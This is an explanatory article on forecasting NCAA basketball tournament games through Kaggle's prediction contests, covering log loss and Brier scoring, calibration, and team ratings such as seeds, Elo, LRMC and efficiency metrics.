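# Forecasting NCAA basketball tournament games: what prediction competitions show about calibrated probabilities

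## The tournament, the competitions and the scoring of probabilities

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) Division I men's basketball tournament, which fans call March Madness, is a knockout competition that decides the American college champion each spring. The NCAA also runs a women's tournament with the same format. Tens of millions of Americans try to predict the results, most of them by picking winners. Kaggle, a data-science website owned by Google, has run a prediction contest called March Machine Learning Mania since 2014. In almost every edition, entrants instead give a probability for every possible game, and the organisers score the probabilities for the games that are played.

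The competitions are an unusually clean test of forecasting because everyone forecasts the same games and commits before the first one starts, and the results are indisputable. But each tournament has only 63 scored games, so a poor forecaster can outscore a good one by chance.

### The bracket

A selection committee announces the field, which in recent years has had 68 teams, on Selection Sunday in mid-March. Eight teams play four preliminary games, and the winners join the other sixty in a bracket of 64. The bracket has four regions of sixteen teams, and the committee ranks the teams within each region by seed, from 1 (best) to 16. In the first round, seed n plays seed 17 − n, so 1 meets 16 and 8 meets 9 (Decary, Bergman and colleagues, 2024, *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness*). If the favourites all win, seed n then meets seed 9 − n. The committee does not reshuffle the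 teams between rounds, so an early upset can leave another team with an easy path several rounds later.

Each game eliminates the loser, so it takes 63 games to get from 64 teams to one. The tournament has six rounds, with 32 games in the first, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and the final, and the champion has to win a game in every round.

Decary and colleagues count an average of 17.79 upsets per tournament between 1985 and 2023, or 28% of games, where an upset is a win for the team with the worse seed. A simple baseline forecast is therefore to give the better-seeded team a 72% chance in every game. A model that uses more information about the two teams should be able to beat this baseline.

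Home-court advantage matters in forecasting the women's tournament. The top four seeds in each region play the first two rounds at home, while men's teams play every game at a neutral site, according to *The Competition*, a worksheet for a statistics class.

The Associated Press (2026), in *What you need to know about the expanded 76-team NCAA Tournament format*, reported that the men's and women's tournaments will each grow to 76 teams in 2027, the first expansion of the men's field since 2011. A knockout with 76 teams needs 75 games. If the main bracket keeps its 64 places, 12 of those games will be preliminary, up from four, and the remaining 63 will be played as they are now.

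### Picking winners and stating probabilities

In an ordinary bracket pool, each participant picks the winners of all 63 games before the first one starts and cannot change the picks afterwards. Under the standard scoring that Decary and colleagues describe, a correct pick earns 1 point in the first round, and the value doubles each round to reach 32 for the final. Each round is worth 32 points in total, so the maximum score is 192.

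Under this scoring, the result of a pool depends largely on the choice of champion. An entrant who names the right champion has picked that team to win all six of its games, which earns 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 points, almost a third of the maximum. Picking all 32 first-round games correctly earns about half as much.

Prizes give entrants another reason to depart from their honest forecasts. Decary and colleagues describe a 2023 pool run by the betting company DraftKings, with 12,605 entries at $100 each, in which the single winning entry took $1 million, 80% of the payout. To win that money, an entrant needs a bracket that is both accurate and unusual, and so has to think about what the other entrants are picking as well as about basketball. A bracket also doesn't record confidence, so a participant who thinks a team has a 51% chance of winning and one who thinks it has a 99% chance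 make the same pick.

*Introduction to the NCAA men's basketball prediction methods issue* (Glickman and Sonas, 2015) describes Kaggle's first NCAA tournament contest, which Glickman and Sonas helped to host. Entrants had four days after Selection Sunday to upload a win probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairs among the 68 teams. The hosts scored only the 63 pairs that met in the main bracket, and all 63 games counted equally. A wrong forecast in the first round didn't affect an entrant's score in the second, because the entrant had already supplied a probability for whichever pairing came up. The hosts left out the preliminary games because they fell inside the four-day window. The contest's FAQ, quoted in *Intel, Kaggle Use March Madness Contest to Teach About Big Data* (Burt, 2014), warned entrants that they might be "predicting them after they occur".

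The file has since grown much longer, reaching 132,133 rows in 2026. *Kaggle Competition*, a guide posted by qrytics, explains that the file pairs every Division I men's team with every other men's team, and does the same for the women, so that people can submit before they know the tournament field. The total matches exactly if one side has 365 teams and the other 363 (66,430 pairs plus 65,703). *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026), an entrant's account of that year, instead attributes the length to 64 teams in each of the two tournaments, but that would produce only 4,032 pairs. Only 126 of the submitted probabilities end up counting.

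### The contest year by year

Intel sponsored the 2014 contest and provided a $15,000 prize. By 2018 Google Cloud had become the partner, and Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced $100,000 across a men's and a women's contest and a data set of more than 40 million plays. The two contests were still separate in 2019, as one entrant's published code, *kaggle march madness 2019*, shows. The pandemic ended both the tournament and the contest in 2020, as the software company ActiveState noted at the time.

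Kaggle's competition used log loss in its early years. Pleuss and Turner (2026), in *Model Deep Dive*, a history of their own entries since 2021, date the switch to the Brier score to 2023. In 2024 Kaggle asked each entrant for between one and 100,000 brackets instead of probabilities, so that year's scores can't be compared with those from other years. CLIST, a site that copies contest listings, tags the 2024 competition "custom metric" and the 2025 one "mse", for mean squared error, which is another name for the Brier score. In *bracket-brain*, krishnaura45 (2025) confirms that the 2025 competition asked for probabilities again.

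The numbers of teams and entries differ because a team could submit more than one set of forecasts. Glickman and Sonas count 243 teams and 428 entries in 2014. For 2015, Arfa (2015), in slides about an entry that finished 79th, gives 341 teams. *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* (2020) gives the number of participants for 2017 and 2018, and mattbatman, in *ncaa ml analysis 2025*, gives the number of competitors for 2025. LaRock reports 3,485 "entries" in 2026, which appears to be the number of places on the leaderboard, one per team. The table keeps each source's unit, and a dash marks a missing count.

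| Year | Metric | Size of field | Format | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Log loss | 243 teams (428 entries) | Men; 2,278 pairs | Glickman and Sonas |
| 2015 | Log loss | 341 teams | Men; probabilities | Arfa |
| 2016 | Log loss | – | Men; probabilities | – |
| 2017 | Log loss | 441 participants | Men; probabilities | *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* |
| 2018 | Log loss | 934 participants (men's contest) | Separate men's and women's contests | *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* |
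| 2019 | Log loss | – | Separate men's and women's contests | – |
| 2020 | – | – | Cancelled | – |
| 2021 | Log loss | 707 leaderboard places | Probabilities | Pleuss and Turner |
| 2022 | Log loss | 930 leaderboard places | Probabilities | Pleuss and Turner |
| 2023 | Brier score | 1,033 leaderboard places | Men and women in one file; all Division I pairs | Pleuss and Turner |
| 2024 | Custom | 821 leaderboard places | 1 to 100,000 brackets | Pleuss and Turner |
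| 2025 | Brier score | 1,727 competitors | Men and women; probabilities | mattbatman |
| 2026 | Brier score | 3,485 "entries" | Men and women in one file; 132,133 rows | LaRock |

### Two ways to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives probability q that the first-named team wins a game. Let y be 1 if that team wins and 0 if it loses. Over N games the two scores are:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q) ]

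Brier score = (1/N) Σ (q − y)²

Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. One of the two terms in the log loss formula is always zero, so each game contributes minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result.

| Forecast | Result | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
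| 50% | either | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 75% | team wins | 0.288 | 0.063 |
| 75% | team loses | 1.386 | 0.563 |
| 99% | team wins | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 99% | team loses | 4.605 | 0.980 |

The two scores diverge in the last row. The penalty for a failed 99% forecast is less than twice that for a failed 75% forecast under the Brier score, but more than three times as large under log loss. A failed 100% forecast receives an infinite log loss, while the worst possible Brier score for a game is 1. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring for prediction tournaments, compares the infinite penalty to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing.

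Giving a losing team a 99% chance of winning instead of 75% adds 0.051 to the average log loss over 63 games. In 2014 the winner scored 0.52951, and Net Prophet (2015), a blog, put the median at around 0.58. One such mistake could therefore add about as much to an entry's score as the gap between first place and the middle of the field. The same mistake adds only 0.007 to a Brier score averaged over 63 games.

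MacKay criticizes the Brier score because it depends partly on how a forecaster divided probability among the results that didn't happen. In soccer, where a match can end in a win, a draw or a loss, it can rank a forecast of 50/30/20 above one of 55/45/0 after a win, even though the second forecast gave the win a higher probability. The problem doesn't arise in basketball, because games can't end in a draw and so there is only one result that didn't happen.

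A score on either scale means little unless you know which games it covers. Glickman and Sonas followed the 2014 leaderboard during the tournament. Halfway through, the two best entries had scores of 0.426 and 0.429. The best score was 0.4753 after 48 games and just above 0.51 with three games left, and the winner finished at 0.52951. Scores worsened because the weak teams dropped out and the remaining games paired more equal opponents. Honest forecasts for such games are near 50%, where nobody can score well.

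Whole years differ in the same way. Arfa gives a winning score of 0.439 and a median of 0.489 for 2015, so the median entrant that year had a comfortably better score than the 2014 champion. Several hundred people are unlikely to have improved that much at forecasting in a year. In *NCAA tournament puts prediction strategies to the test*, Ehrenberg relayed a likelier explanation during the 2015 tournament, that the good teams that year were very good and the weak ones were not good at all. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores between tournaments, and the same problem arises within a single contest. LaRock's 2026 entry had a Brier score of 0.142 on the men's games and 0.099 on the women's, and picked 46 and 55 winners respectively. That alone doesn't show that LaRock's women's model was better, since the women's games may have been easier to predict.

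### Why honest probabilities score best

Kaggle's two scoring rules have the advantage of being proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he or she believes.

For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability that the team wins and q the forecast. With probability p the team wins and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it loses and the score is q². The expected score is

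p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), reflects the uncertainty of the game. It doesn't contain q, so even a forecaster who knew p exactly couldn't reduce it. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about p, and it is zero only when q = p. If a team's true chance of winning is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 100% raises that to 0.30, and a forecast of 90% raises it to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

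Log loss also rewards honest forecasts. If a team's true chance of winning is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. For small errors, MacKay's analysis puts the penalty at roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), so the same error is penalised more the closer p is to 0 or 1. Log loss penalises a two-point error about five times as heavily for a 95% favourite as for an even game, while the Brier score penalises both equally. Saying 90% about a 70% team gives an expected log loss of 0.765, which is worse than the 0.693 from saying 50%. When Kaggle switched from log loss to the Brier score in 2023, honest forecasting remained the best policy on average, but lopsided games could do much less damage to an entry.

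Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Scoring by the distance between forecast and result, without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. For the 70% team, an honest forecast has an expected distance of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has 0.30. Counting correct picks doesn't reward exaggeration, but it treats every forecast above 50% the same. Glickman and Sonas report that eight teams of forecasters got 46 or more of the 63 games right in 2014, and the count cannot show which of them had the better probabilities.

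Adjusting a model's output by hand can improve the expected Brier score, because the penalty depends on the distance from the true probability and the model's own forecast may be wrong. If a model gives a favourite 93% and the truth is 88%, trimming the forecast to 90% cuts the expected penalty from 0.0025 to 0.0004. LaRock therefore went too far in concluding from this sort of algebra that such adjustments are "mathematically guaranteed" to make the score worse. The algebra does support a warning against shading forecasts away from one's own best estimate, but it takes data to determine whether a person's hunches improve on a model.

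Propriety is also limited because it concerns the expected score, while a contest awards prizes by rank. MacKay notes that a prize for finishing first is a non-linear function of the score and can make it worthwhile to submit something other than one's true beliefs. The 2017 winner took rivals' likely entries into account, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

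### Calibration and discrimination

A good score reflects both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if teams given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely winners from likely losers. A common measure of it is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen win had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen loss. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than sorting the games at random, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same if a forecaster makes every probability far too extreme but keeps them in the same order.

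An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the first-named team wins 50 of 100 games. In one group of 50 games it is strong and wins 40, and in the other 50 it is weak and wins 10. A coin-flipper gives the first-named team a 50% chance in every game. A careful forecaster recognizes the two groups and gives it 80% in the first and 20% in the second. A bold forecaster also recognizes them but gives 95% and 5%.

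| | Brier score | Log loss | Average calibration gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Careful forecaster | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Bold forecaster | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The coin-flipper is perfectly calibrated, because teams given 50% won 50% of the time, but the forecasts are useless. The bold forecaster is badly calibrated and still beats the coin-flipper on both scores, because knowing which teams are strong improves the scores more here than exaggerating the probabilities worsens them. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't always mean better calibration.

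The Brier score splits neatly into parts that show what happened. Put the games into groups that share a forecast. Let f be the overall share of wins, and for each group k let n_k be the number of games, q_k the forecast and f_k the share of wins. Then, with signs arranged so that lower is better, the decomposition MacKay sets out is

Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − f)² + (1/N) Σ n_k (q_k − f_k)²

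The first part, usually called uncertainty, depends only on the games. The second, resolution, is the credit for finding groups of games whose results differ from the average. The third, confusingly named reliability, is the penalty for poor calibration. All three forecasters above start with an uncertainty of 0.25. The coin-flipper gets no credit and no penalty. The careful forecaster gets a credit of 0.09, for a score of 0.16. The bold forecaster gets the same credit but a penalty of 0.0225, for a score of 0.1825. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a theoretical paper, merges the first two parts into a "refinement" score, the Brier score that would remain if the forecaster kept the groups but corrected the probability given to each.

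The Brier score depends on sharpness as well as calibration, but people still read it as a measure of calibration alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, labels a score of 0.20 "good calibration". In the men's tournament, giving the better seed a 72% chance in every game would score about 0.20 in an average year, and so could a sharper forecaster with a calibration problem. *Darts Analysis* (2025) gives the simplest counterexample, a fair coin, for which a 50% forecast is exactly right but always scores 0.25. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) objects that the Brier score can favour a confident model over a better-calibrated one, as it favours the bold forecaster over the coin-flipper here. This isn't a defect for someone trying to win a contest, but it is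 for someone who wants to know whether a stated 80% can be taken at face value.

To find that out, one looks at calibration directly. A reliability diagram sorts forecasts into bins, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the share of games won. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The bold forecaster's diagram would have one point at (0.95, 0.80), below the line, and another at (0.05, 0.20), above it, which is the usual signature of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between forecast and win rate, weighted by the number of games in each bin:

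ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |f_k − q_k|

This is the "average calibration gap" in the table above. The distinction also appears in real forecasts. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) trained neural networks on Kaggle's data and found that a model with a better AUC produced slightly overconfident probabilities.

ECE is unreliable for a single 63-game tournament because it needs many games. Dividing 63 forecasts among ten bins leaves about six in each. If a forecaster gives six teams a 70% chance of winning and 70% is exactly right, the share that win will still have a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is an ordinary result even for a flawless forecaster. With 60 games in the bin, the standard deviation falls to 6 points, but collecting that many games would take about ten men's tournaments.

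## How seeds, Elo ratings and efficiency metrics measure a team

To give a probability for every possible game, a forecaster must compare teams that have mostly never played each other. Forecasters usually reduce each team to a few numbers that measure its strength, then convert the difference between two teams into a probability. The simplest of these numbers is the seed, which is listed in the bracket. Others are computed from a season of box scores.

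### Seeds

A seed reflects the committee's view of a team's whole season, but it is a coarse measure because the best and worst of the four 5 seeds get the same number.

BracketOdds' *Seed Records*, a page from the University of Illinois, lists the seeds' records against each other since 1985. Each first-round pairing occurs four times a year, so there have been 164 games per pairing over 41 tournaments. The last column of the table gives the forecast from a simple benchmark that Kaggle published in 2014 for entrants to beat.

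| Pairing | Record of the better seed, 1985–2026 | Share won | Kaggle's seed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 16 | 162–2 | 98.8% | 95% |
| 2 v 15 | 153–11 | 93.3% | 89% |
| 3 v 14 | 141–23 | 86.0% | 83% |
| 4 v 13 | 131–33 | 79.9% | 77% |
| 5 v 12 | 106–58 | 64.6% | 71% |
| 6 v 11 | 100–64 | 61.0% | 65% |
| 7 v 10 | 101–63 | 61.6% | 59% |
| 8 v 9 | 77–87 | 47.0% | 53% |

Stoudt, Santana and Baumer (2014), in *In Pursuit of Perfection*, an account of their own entry, give the benchmark's formula:

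P(better seed wins) = 0.50 + 0.03 × (difference in seeds)

This straight line's predictions are within about six percentage points of the historical win rate in every first-round pairing. In 2014 it scored a log loss of 0.600, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% for every game and 0.52951 for the winner. Seeds alone were therefore enough to achieve more than half of the winner's improvement over predicting 50%. Stoudt and colleagues report a median score of 0.566 and a mean of 0.576 across entries, so Net Prophet's rough figure of 0.58 for the median is closer to the mean.

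An older formula, which Schwertman, McCready and Howard proposed in 1991, gives seed i a chance of j/(i + j) against seed j. For first-round pairings, this equals about 0.50 + 0.029 × the difference in seeds, which is almost exactly Kaggle's line. The two can differ more later in the bracket. When a 1 seed plays a 2 seed, the older formula gives the 1 seed a 67% chance and Kaggle's line gives it 53%. The 1 seeds have won 42 of 72 such games, or 58%.

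Many seed pairings are too rare for the historical record alone to give reliable probabilities. *What is the probability of a 16 seed beating a 1 seed* (2013), a statistical blog post, reported that the better-seeded team had won all four games with a seed difference of 12 and every game with a difference of 15. A forecast copied from that record would have given 1 seeds a 100% chance against 16 seeds, but a 16 seed won for the first time in 2018, according to Data Skeptic's *ELO Ratings for NCAA Basketball*. Some oddities in the current table are probably noise. The 9 seeds have won more than half of their games against 8 seeds, but they have won only 7 of 85 against 1 seeds, while the 8 seeds have won 16 of 77.

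BracketOdds also compares the years up to 2010 with the years since, and marks the 1 v 16, 2 v 15 and 6 v 11 pairings as significantly worse for the favourite in the later period. The evidence for 1 v 16 is thin, because two wins by 16 seeds placed at random among the 164 games would both fall in the most recent 60 about 13% of the time. The change in the 6 seeds' record against 11 seeds is more striking, from 71–33 to 29–31.

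*Researchers explore accuracy of NCAA men's basketball* (2014), a summary of work at San Diego State University, reports that the committee favoured teams from the major conferences and that teams from smaller conferences did better than their seeds suggested. Seeds are least informative at the end of the tournament, when most of the remaining teams have good seeds. In *Seeding in the NCAA Men's Basketball Tournament*, Jacobson found no significant difference between the win percentages of 1, 2 and 3 seeds in any of the last three rounds of the tournaments from 1985 to 2009.

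Kaggle's second benchmark in 2014 used the Rating Percentage Index (RPI), which combines a team's winning percentage with that of its opponents. It turned a team's rank r on the index into a rating, and the gap between two ratings into a probability:

R = 100 − 4 ln(r + 1) − r/22

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/15))

The formula only makes sense if the input r is a team's rank, because the rating R falls as r rises. Stoudt and colleagues instead describe the input as the index itself, with higher numbers better. The first-ranked team gets a rating of 97.2 and the fiftieth gets 82.0, which gives the first a 91% chance of beating the fiftieth.

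### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. Every team has a number, and the difference between two teams' numbers gives an expected score, which is the probability that team A beats team B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from the expectation:

New R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is a constant that the forecaster chooses. Suppose a team rated 1500 plays one rated 1400. The favourite's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If it wins, it gains 0.36 × K points and its opponent loses the same number. That is 36 points with K = 100, the value in *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning*, and about 7 with K = 20. If the favourite loses, its rating falls by 64 points with K = 100 and by about 13 with K = 20.

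After that one win, the forecast for a rematch rises from 64% to 73% with K = 100, but only to 66% with K = 20. According to Silver Bulletin's *Introducing COOPER* (2026), which explains forecaster Nate Silver's basketball ratings, ratings zigzag when K is too high, so teams that have just gained rating points tend to lose some, and lag when K is too low, so those teams tend to gain more.

Data Skeptic chose K more simply, by looking for the value at which the higher-rated team had won the largest share of past tournament games. Values of 32 and 33 tied at just under 71.2%, and it chose 32 because that had the better log loss in the last two tournaments. Counting winners ignores the probabilities, which are what the contest scores. Picking the better seed is also right about 71% of the time. Still, an entry based only on these Elo ratings finished 44th of 934 in 2018. Data Skeptic attributes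 this partly to the year's many upsets, which helped because its probabilities for favourites were modest. The same ratings would have come 135th of 598 in 2016 and 210th of 442 in 2017, even though Data Skeptic had used those two tournaments in choosing K.

College players graduate or leave, so a team's rating from last spring is only partly valid in the autumn. Most Elo systems therefore move each team's rating part of the way back towards an average. Data Skeptic goes halfway to the mean of the team's conference, so a team at 1800 in a conference averaging 1500 starts the next season at 1650. Silver Bulletin moves men's teams 30% of the way (to 1710 in this example) and women's teams 20%, because women can't join the professional league until they are 22 and rosters change less. It then adjusts the ratings using preseason polls. Because these starting values are crude, Silver Bulletin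 doubles K at the start of a season and returns it to normal by about a team's fifteenth game.

The basic formula treats a one-point win and a thirty-point win alike. Silver Bulletin's *How our SBCB ratings and NCAA tournament forecasts work* describes Silver's earlier system, which multiplied the update by (3 + s)^0.85, where s is the margin. The multiplier is 8.9 for a 10-point win and 14.4 for a 20-point win, so doubling the margin adds only 62%. The system limited the effect of margin because coaches rest their best players once a game is safe and late fouling distorts the scores of close games. COOPER, the newer system, counts margins in full. It compares the actual margin with the expected one and adds a bonus of about six points for winning. A 35-point favourite that wins by one now loses rating points, whereas it would have gained them under the old system.

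Elo's weakness is that it doesn't re-evaluate earlier games. If a team wins in November against an underrated opponent, it gets credit for beating a mediocre team, even if the opponent later proves to be excellent. An Elo rating is also for the school, regardless of who is playing. Silver Bulletin estimates that a top college player can be worth 7 to 10 points a game compared with a replacement, and it has to adjust for injuries separately.

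### Ratings fitted to a whole season

The alternative is to take all of a season's games at once and find the set of strengths that fits them best. The simplest version is a linear model of point margins with one strength per team:

margin of A over B = strength of A − strength of B + error

Least squares then finds the strengths that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Suppose A beats B by 10, B beats C by 5 and A beats C by 9. No set of strengths fits all three results, because the first two imply that A would beat C by 15. The least-squares strengths are 6.3 for A, −1.7 for B and −4.7 for C, which imply margins of 8, 3 and 11. The order of the games doesn't affect the strengths, and beating C counts for more if C later does well against others.

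*Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* fits a model of this kind separately for each season and for men and women. Its formula has no term for home court, so a team with many home games will look somewhat better than it is. Kaggle's third benchmark in 2014, the "Chess Metric", was nearly the same. It converted each margin into a game score between 0 and 1, then converted that score into a rating difference. In the version Stoudt and colleagues print, the two steps cancel out and leave the margin in points.

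*A Logistic Regression/Markov Chain Model For NCAA Basketball* (Kvam and Sokol, 2006) describes a different method, usually known as LRMC. A hypothetical voter who currently believes that team A is the best in the country picks one of A's games at random, then either stays with A or switches to that opponent. As the voter repeats this process, the share of time spent on each team settles at a fixed value, which is the team's rating. A team rates highly if the voter switches to it often, especially from other strong teams, and is slow to leave. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, works similarly, and Stoudt and colleagues used it in their 2014 entry.

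In earlier versions of this method the voter moved to the winner of the chosen game with a fixed probability. Kvam and Sokol wanted that probability to depend on the margin and on who was at home. The difficulty is that nobody can observe which of two teams is really better. They got round it with pairs of conference teams that play each other twice a season, once on each court. From four seasons of such pairs they estimated the chance that a team that had won by x points at home would also win the away game:

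s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.0292x − 0.6228)))

A team that had won by 20 at home had only a 49% chance of winning the return game. Winning a close game barely predicted the result of the return game. Teams that won at home by one to three points won about 35% of their return games, and teams that lost at home by the same margin won about 33%. A rating that uses only wins and losses would still raise the first group and lower the second.

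The method is weakest in its next step, which converts these figures to a neutral court. Kvam and Sokol assumed that home court adds a fixed number of points, and that a team with an even chance in the return game must have won at home by twice that number. Their formula gives an even chance after a 21.3-point home win, which makes home court worth almost 11 points. Data Skeptic's tests put it at about four. A likely explanation is that a single game's margin is mostly noise, so teams that win big at home tend to do much worse in the return game for reasons unrelated to the court. Taken literally, the formula implies that after a five-point home win, the visitors are slightly more likely (54%) to be the better team.

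Later work suggests that the logistic regression was the part of LRMC to improve. *An Improved LRMC Method for NCAA Basketball Prediction* (Brown, 2011) replaced it with empirical Bayes models, which pull noisy estimates towards the average, and got a statistically significant improvement. Georgia Tech's *What is LRMC?* lists a Bayesian version of the rankings alongside the classic one.

Kvam and Sokol also tested how much of a season the method needs. Its tournament forecasts improved until mid-February but not after. Using rankings from the end of the previous season still gave 92% as many correct picks as using up-to-date rankings, though guessing would have given nearly 70% as many.

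### Points per possession

Margins depend on how fast teams play. Silver Bulletin notes that a slow team expected to beat an average opponent 65–55 will win more often than a fast team expected to win 90–80, because points are scarcer in the slow game. Efficiency metrics remove the effect of pace by dividing points by possessions.

Box scores don't record possessions, so analysts estimate them. *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, a notebook that an entrant in that year's contest published, uses a standard sort of formula:

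possessions = FGA − OR + TO + 0.475 × FTA

FGA is the number of shots from the field, OR is offensive rebounds, TO is turnovers, and FTA is free throws attempted. An offensive rebound lets a team shoot again in the same possession, so the formula subtracts it. Each free throw adds slightly less than half a possession because most come in pairs and some follow a basket that already counts as a shot.

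In an invented game, a team scored 78 points with 60 shots, 10 offensive rebounds, 12 turnovers and 20 free throws. It had 60 − 10 + 12 + (0.475 × 20) = 71.5 possessions, so its offensive efficiency was 109.1 points per 100 possessions. Its opponent scored 70 points with 58 shots, 8 offensive rebounds, 11 turnovers and 22 free throws. That comes to 71.45 possessions and 98.0 points per 100, which is the winner's defensive efficiency. The winner's net rating is the difference between the two efficiencies, 11.1.

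These raw figures flatter teams with easy schedules. Ken Pomeroy, whose site KenPom publishes the best-known college ratings, adjusts each game for the opponent:

adjusted offensive efficiency = raw efficiency × national average / opponent's adjusted defensive efficiency

If the national average is 105, the 109.1 is adjusted to 120.6 against an opponent that usually allows 95, and to 102.3 against a poor defence that usually allows 112. The opponent's figure also depends on the teams it has played, so all the teams' ratings must be calculated together. Pomeroy averages the adjusted games, giving more weight to recent ones, and corrects for home court by 1.4% on each side.

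The 2026 notebook weights recent games much more heavily than a simple season average. A game played 15 days before a team's latest one counts 37% as much as the latest game, and one played 30 days before counts 14% as much. The rating therefore reflects a late improvement or an injury, but a handful of games dominate it.

To get from efficiencies to a chance of winning, Pomeroy first computes how often a team would beat an average opponent, using a "Pythagorean" formula that baseball analysts made popular:

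W = O^x / (O^x + D^x)

O and D are adjusted offensive and defensive efficiency, and the exponent x was 11.5 at first and 10.25 from the 2012 season. A team with O = 115 and D = 95 gets W = 88%, and one with O = 110 and D = 100 gets 73%. A second formula, log5, divides the first team's odds by the second's to get the odds that the first beats the second. The first team's odds are 7.09 to 1 and the second's are 2.66 to 1, so the first should win with odds of 2.67 to 1, or 73%.

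Pomeroy chose the original exponent by applying each team's final rating to games from the same season. The final ratings already reflected those games, and he acknowledged that this leakage made the exponent a little too high for prediction. More rigorous testing later led him to the lower value.

Efficiency ratings don't include injury information, and they measure a team against an average opponent. EvanMiya's *Introducing "Relative Ratings" and an all-new Matchup Preview* points out that this makes them less informative about a particular matchup, where one team's style may work unusually well against the other's.

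### Composite rankings

Dozens of people publish college rankings, and averaging them is an easy way to reduce the effect of errors in any one ranking. Kaggle's data include a file of "Massey ordinals", which gives each men's team's rank in many systems through the season, but there is no equivalent for women's teams. The 2026 notebook calculates the mean and median of each team's ranks, and the standard deviation to measure how much the ranks vary between systems.

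Ranks don't show how far apart teams are in strength. The gap between 1st and 11th is usually much bigger than the gap between 101st and 111th. In the 1990s, Schwertman and colleagues addressed this by assuming that team strengths follow a bell curve and replacing each rank with the matching point on the curve. With 325 teams, this makes the first gap more than ten times as big as the second.

Silver Bulletin combines ratings instead of ranks. For its tournament forecasts, it puts two systems on the same scale, then gives COOPER five-eighths of the weight and the other system three-eighths. The other system is Pomeroy's for the men and Her Hoop Stats for the women. Silver Bulletin used to average several more systems but stopped, partly to save work.

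### From a difference to a probability

Elo and log5 come with their own formulas for a probability. For anything else, the standard tool is logistic regression:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is the difference between the two teams in seed, Elo rating or efficiency, and each b is a weight. The software sets the weights to minimize log loss on past games. The curve is steepest near 50%, so an extra point of strength changes the win probability most when the teams are evenly matched. The curve never reaches 0 or 1. Elo's expected score follows the same curve, with the rating difference as its only input and a fixed weight of 0.00576 per rating point.

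Without a constant in the formula, swapping the two teams turns a 70% chance of winning into 30%, as it should on a neutral court. Kvam and Sokol needed a constant of 0.67 for the home team when they fitted regular-season games, which made that team a 66% favourite against an equal opponent. They removed the constant for the tournament.

A rating in points can also be converted into a win probability. Margins vary around the expected margin with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so if the errors follow a normal curve, a 5-point favourite wins 68% of the time and a 10-point favourite 82%. The same conversion works for a bookmaker's point spread. The results agree fairly well with Elo. Silver Bulletin equates one scoreboard point with 28.5 Elo points in men's games, so a 100-point Elo advantage equals about 3.5 scoreboard points. That converts to a 62–63% chance of winning, compared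 with 64% from the Elo formula.

The two methods don't always agree so well. Kvam and Sokol offered both for their own LRMC ratings. When two teams' ratings differ by 0.001, going through the expected margin gives the higher-rated team an 80% chance of winning, while fitting the probability directly gives it 86%. Kvam and Sokol conceded that they did not yet have a good way to derive probabilities from LRMC. This hardly matters for picking winners, but it is a serious problem in a contest that scores probabilities.

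A 12 seed has to win twice before it can meet a 1 seed, so one that reaches that game is probably better than its Selection Sunday rating indicated. For this reason, Silver Bulletin's simulations raise a team's rating after every simulated win. A Kaggle entrant can make the same correction in the submission file before the tournament.

### Seeds against ratings before 2014

Researchers had compared these measures for years before Kaggle's first contest, mostly by counting how many winners each predicted correctly. *Are sports seedings good predictors?* (Boulier and Stekler, 1999) is a partial exception because it judged its forecasts by the Brier score. It predicted college basketball and tennis results from the difference in seeds, using a probit regression, which is similar to logistic regression. Seeds were useful on their own, and the regression improved on them.

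Kvam and Sokol ran the broadest comparison, on all 378 games in the six tournaments from 2000 to 2005. The table shows how many games the higher-ranked team won under each method, counting half a win when the two teams were ranked equally.

| Method | Winners out of 378 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LRMC | 277 | 73.3% |
| Las Vegas point spreads | 273½ | 72.4% |
| Sheridan's betting odds | 268½ | 71.0% |
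| Massey ratings | 268 | 70.9% |
| Coaches' poll | 266½ | 70.5% |
| Associated Press poll | 266 | 70.4% |
| Seeds | 265 | 70.1% |
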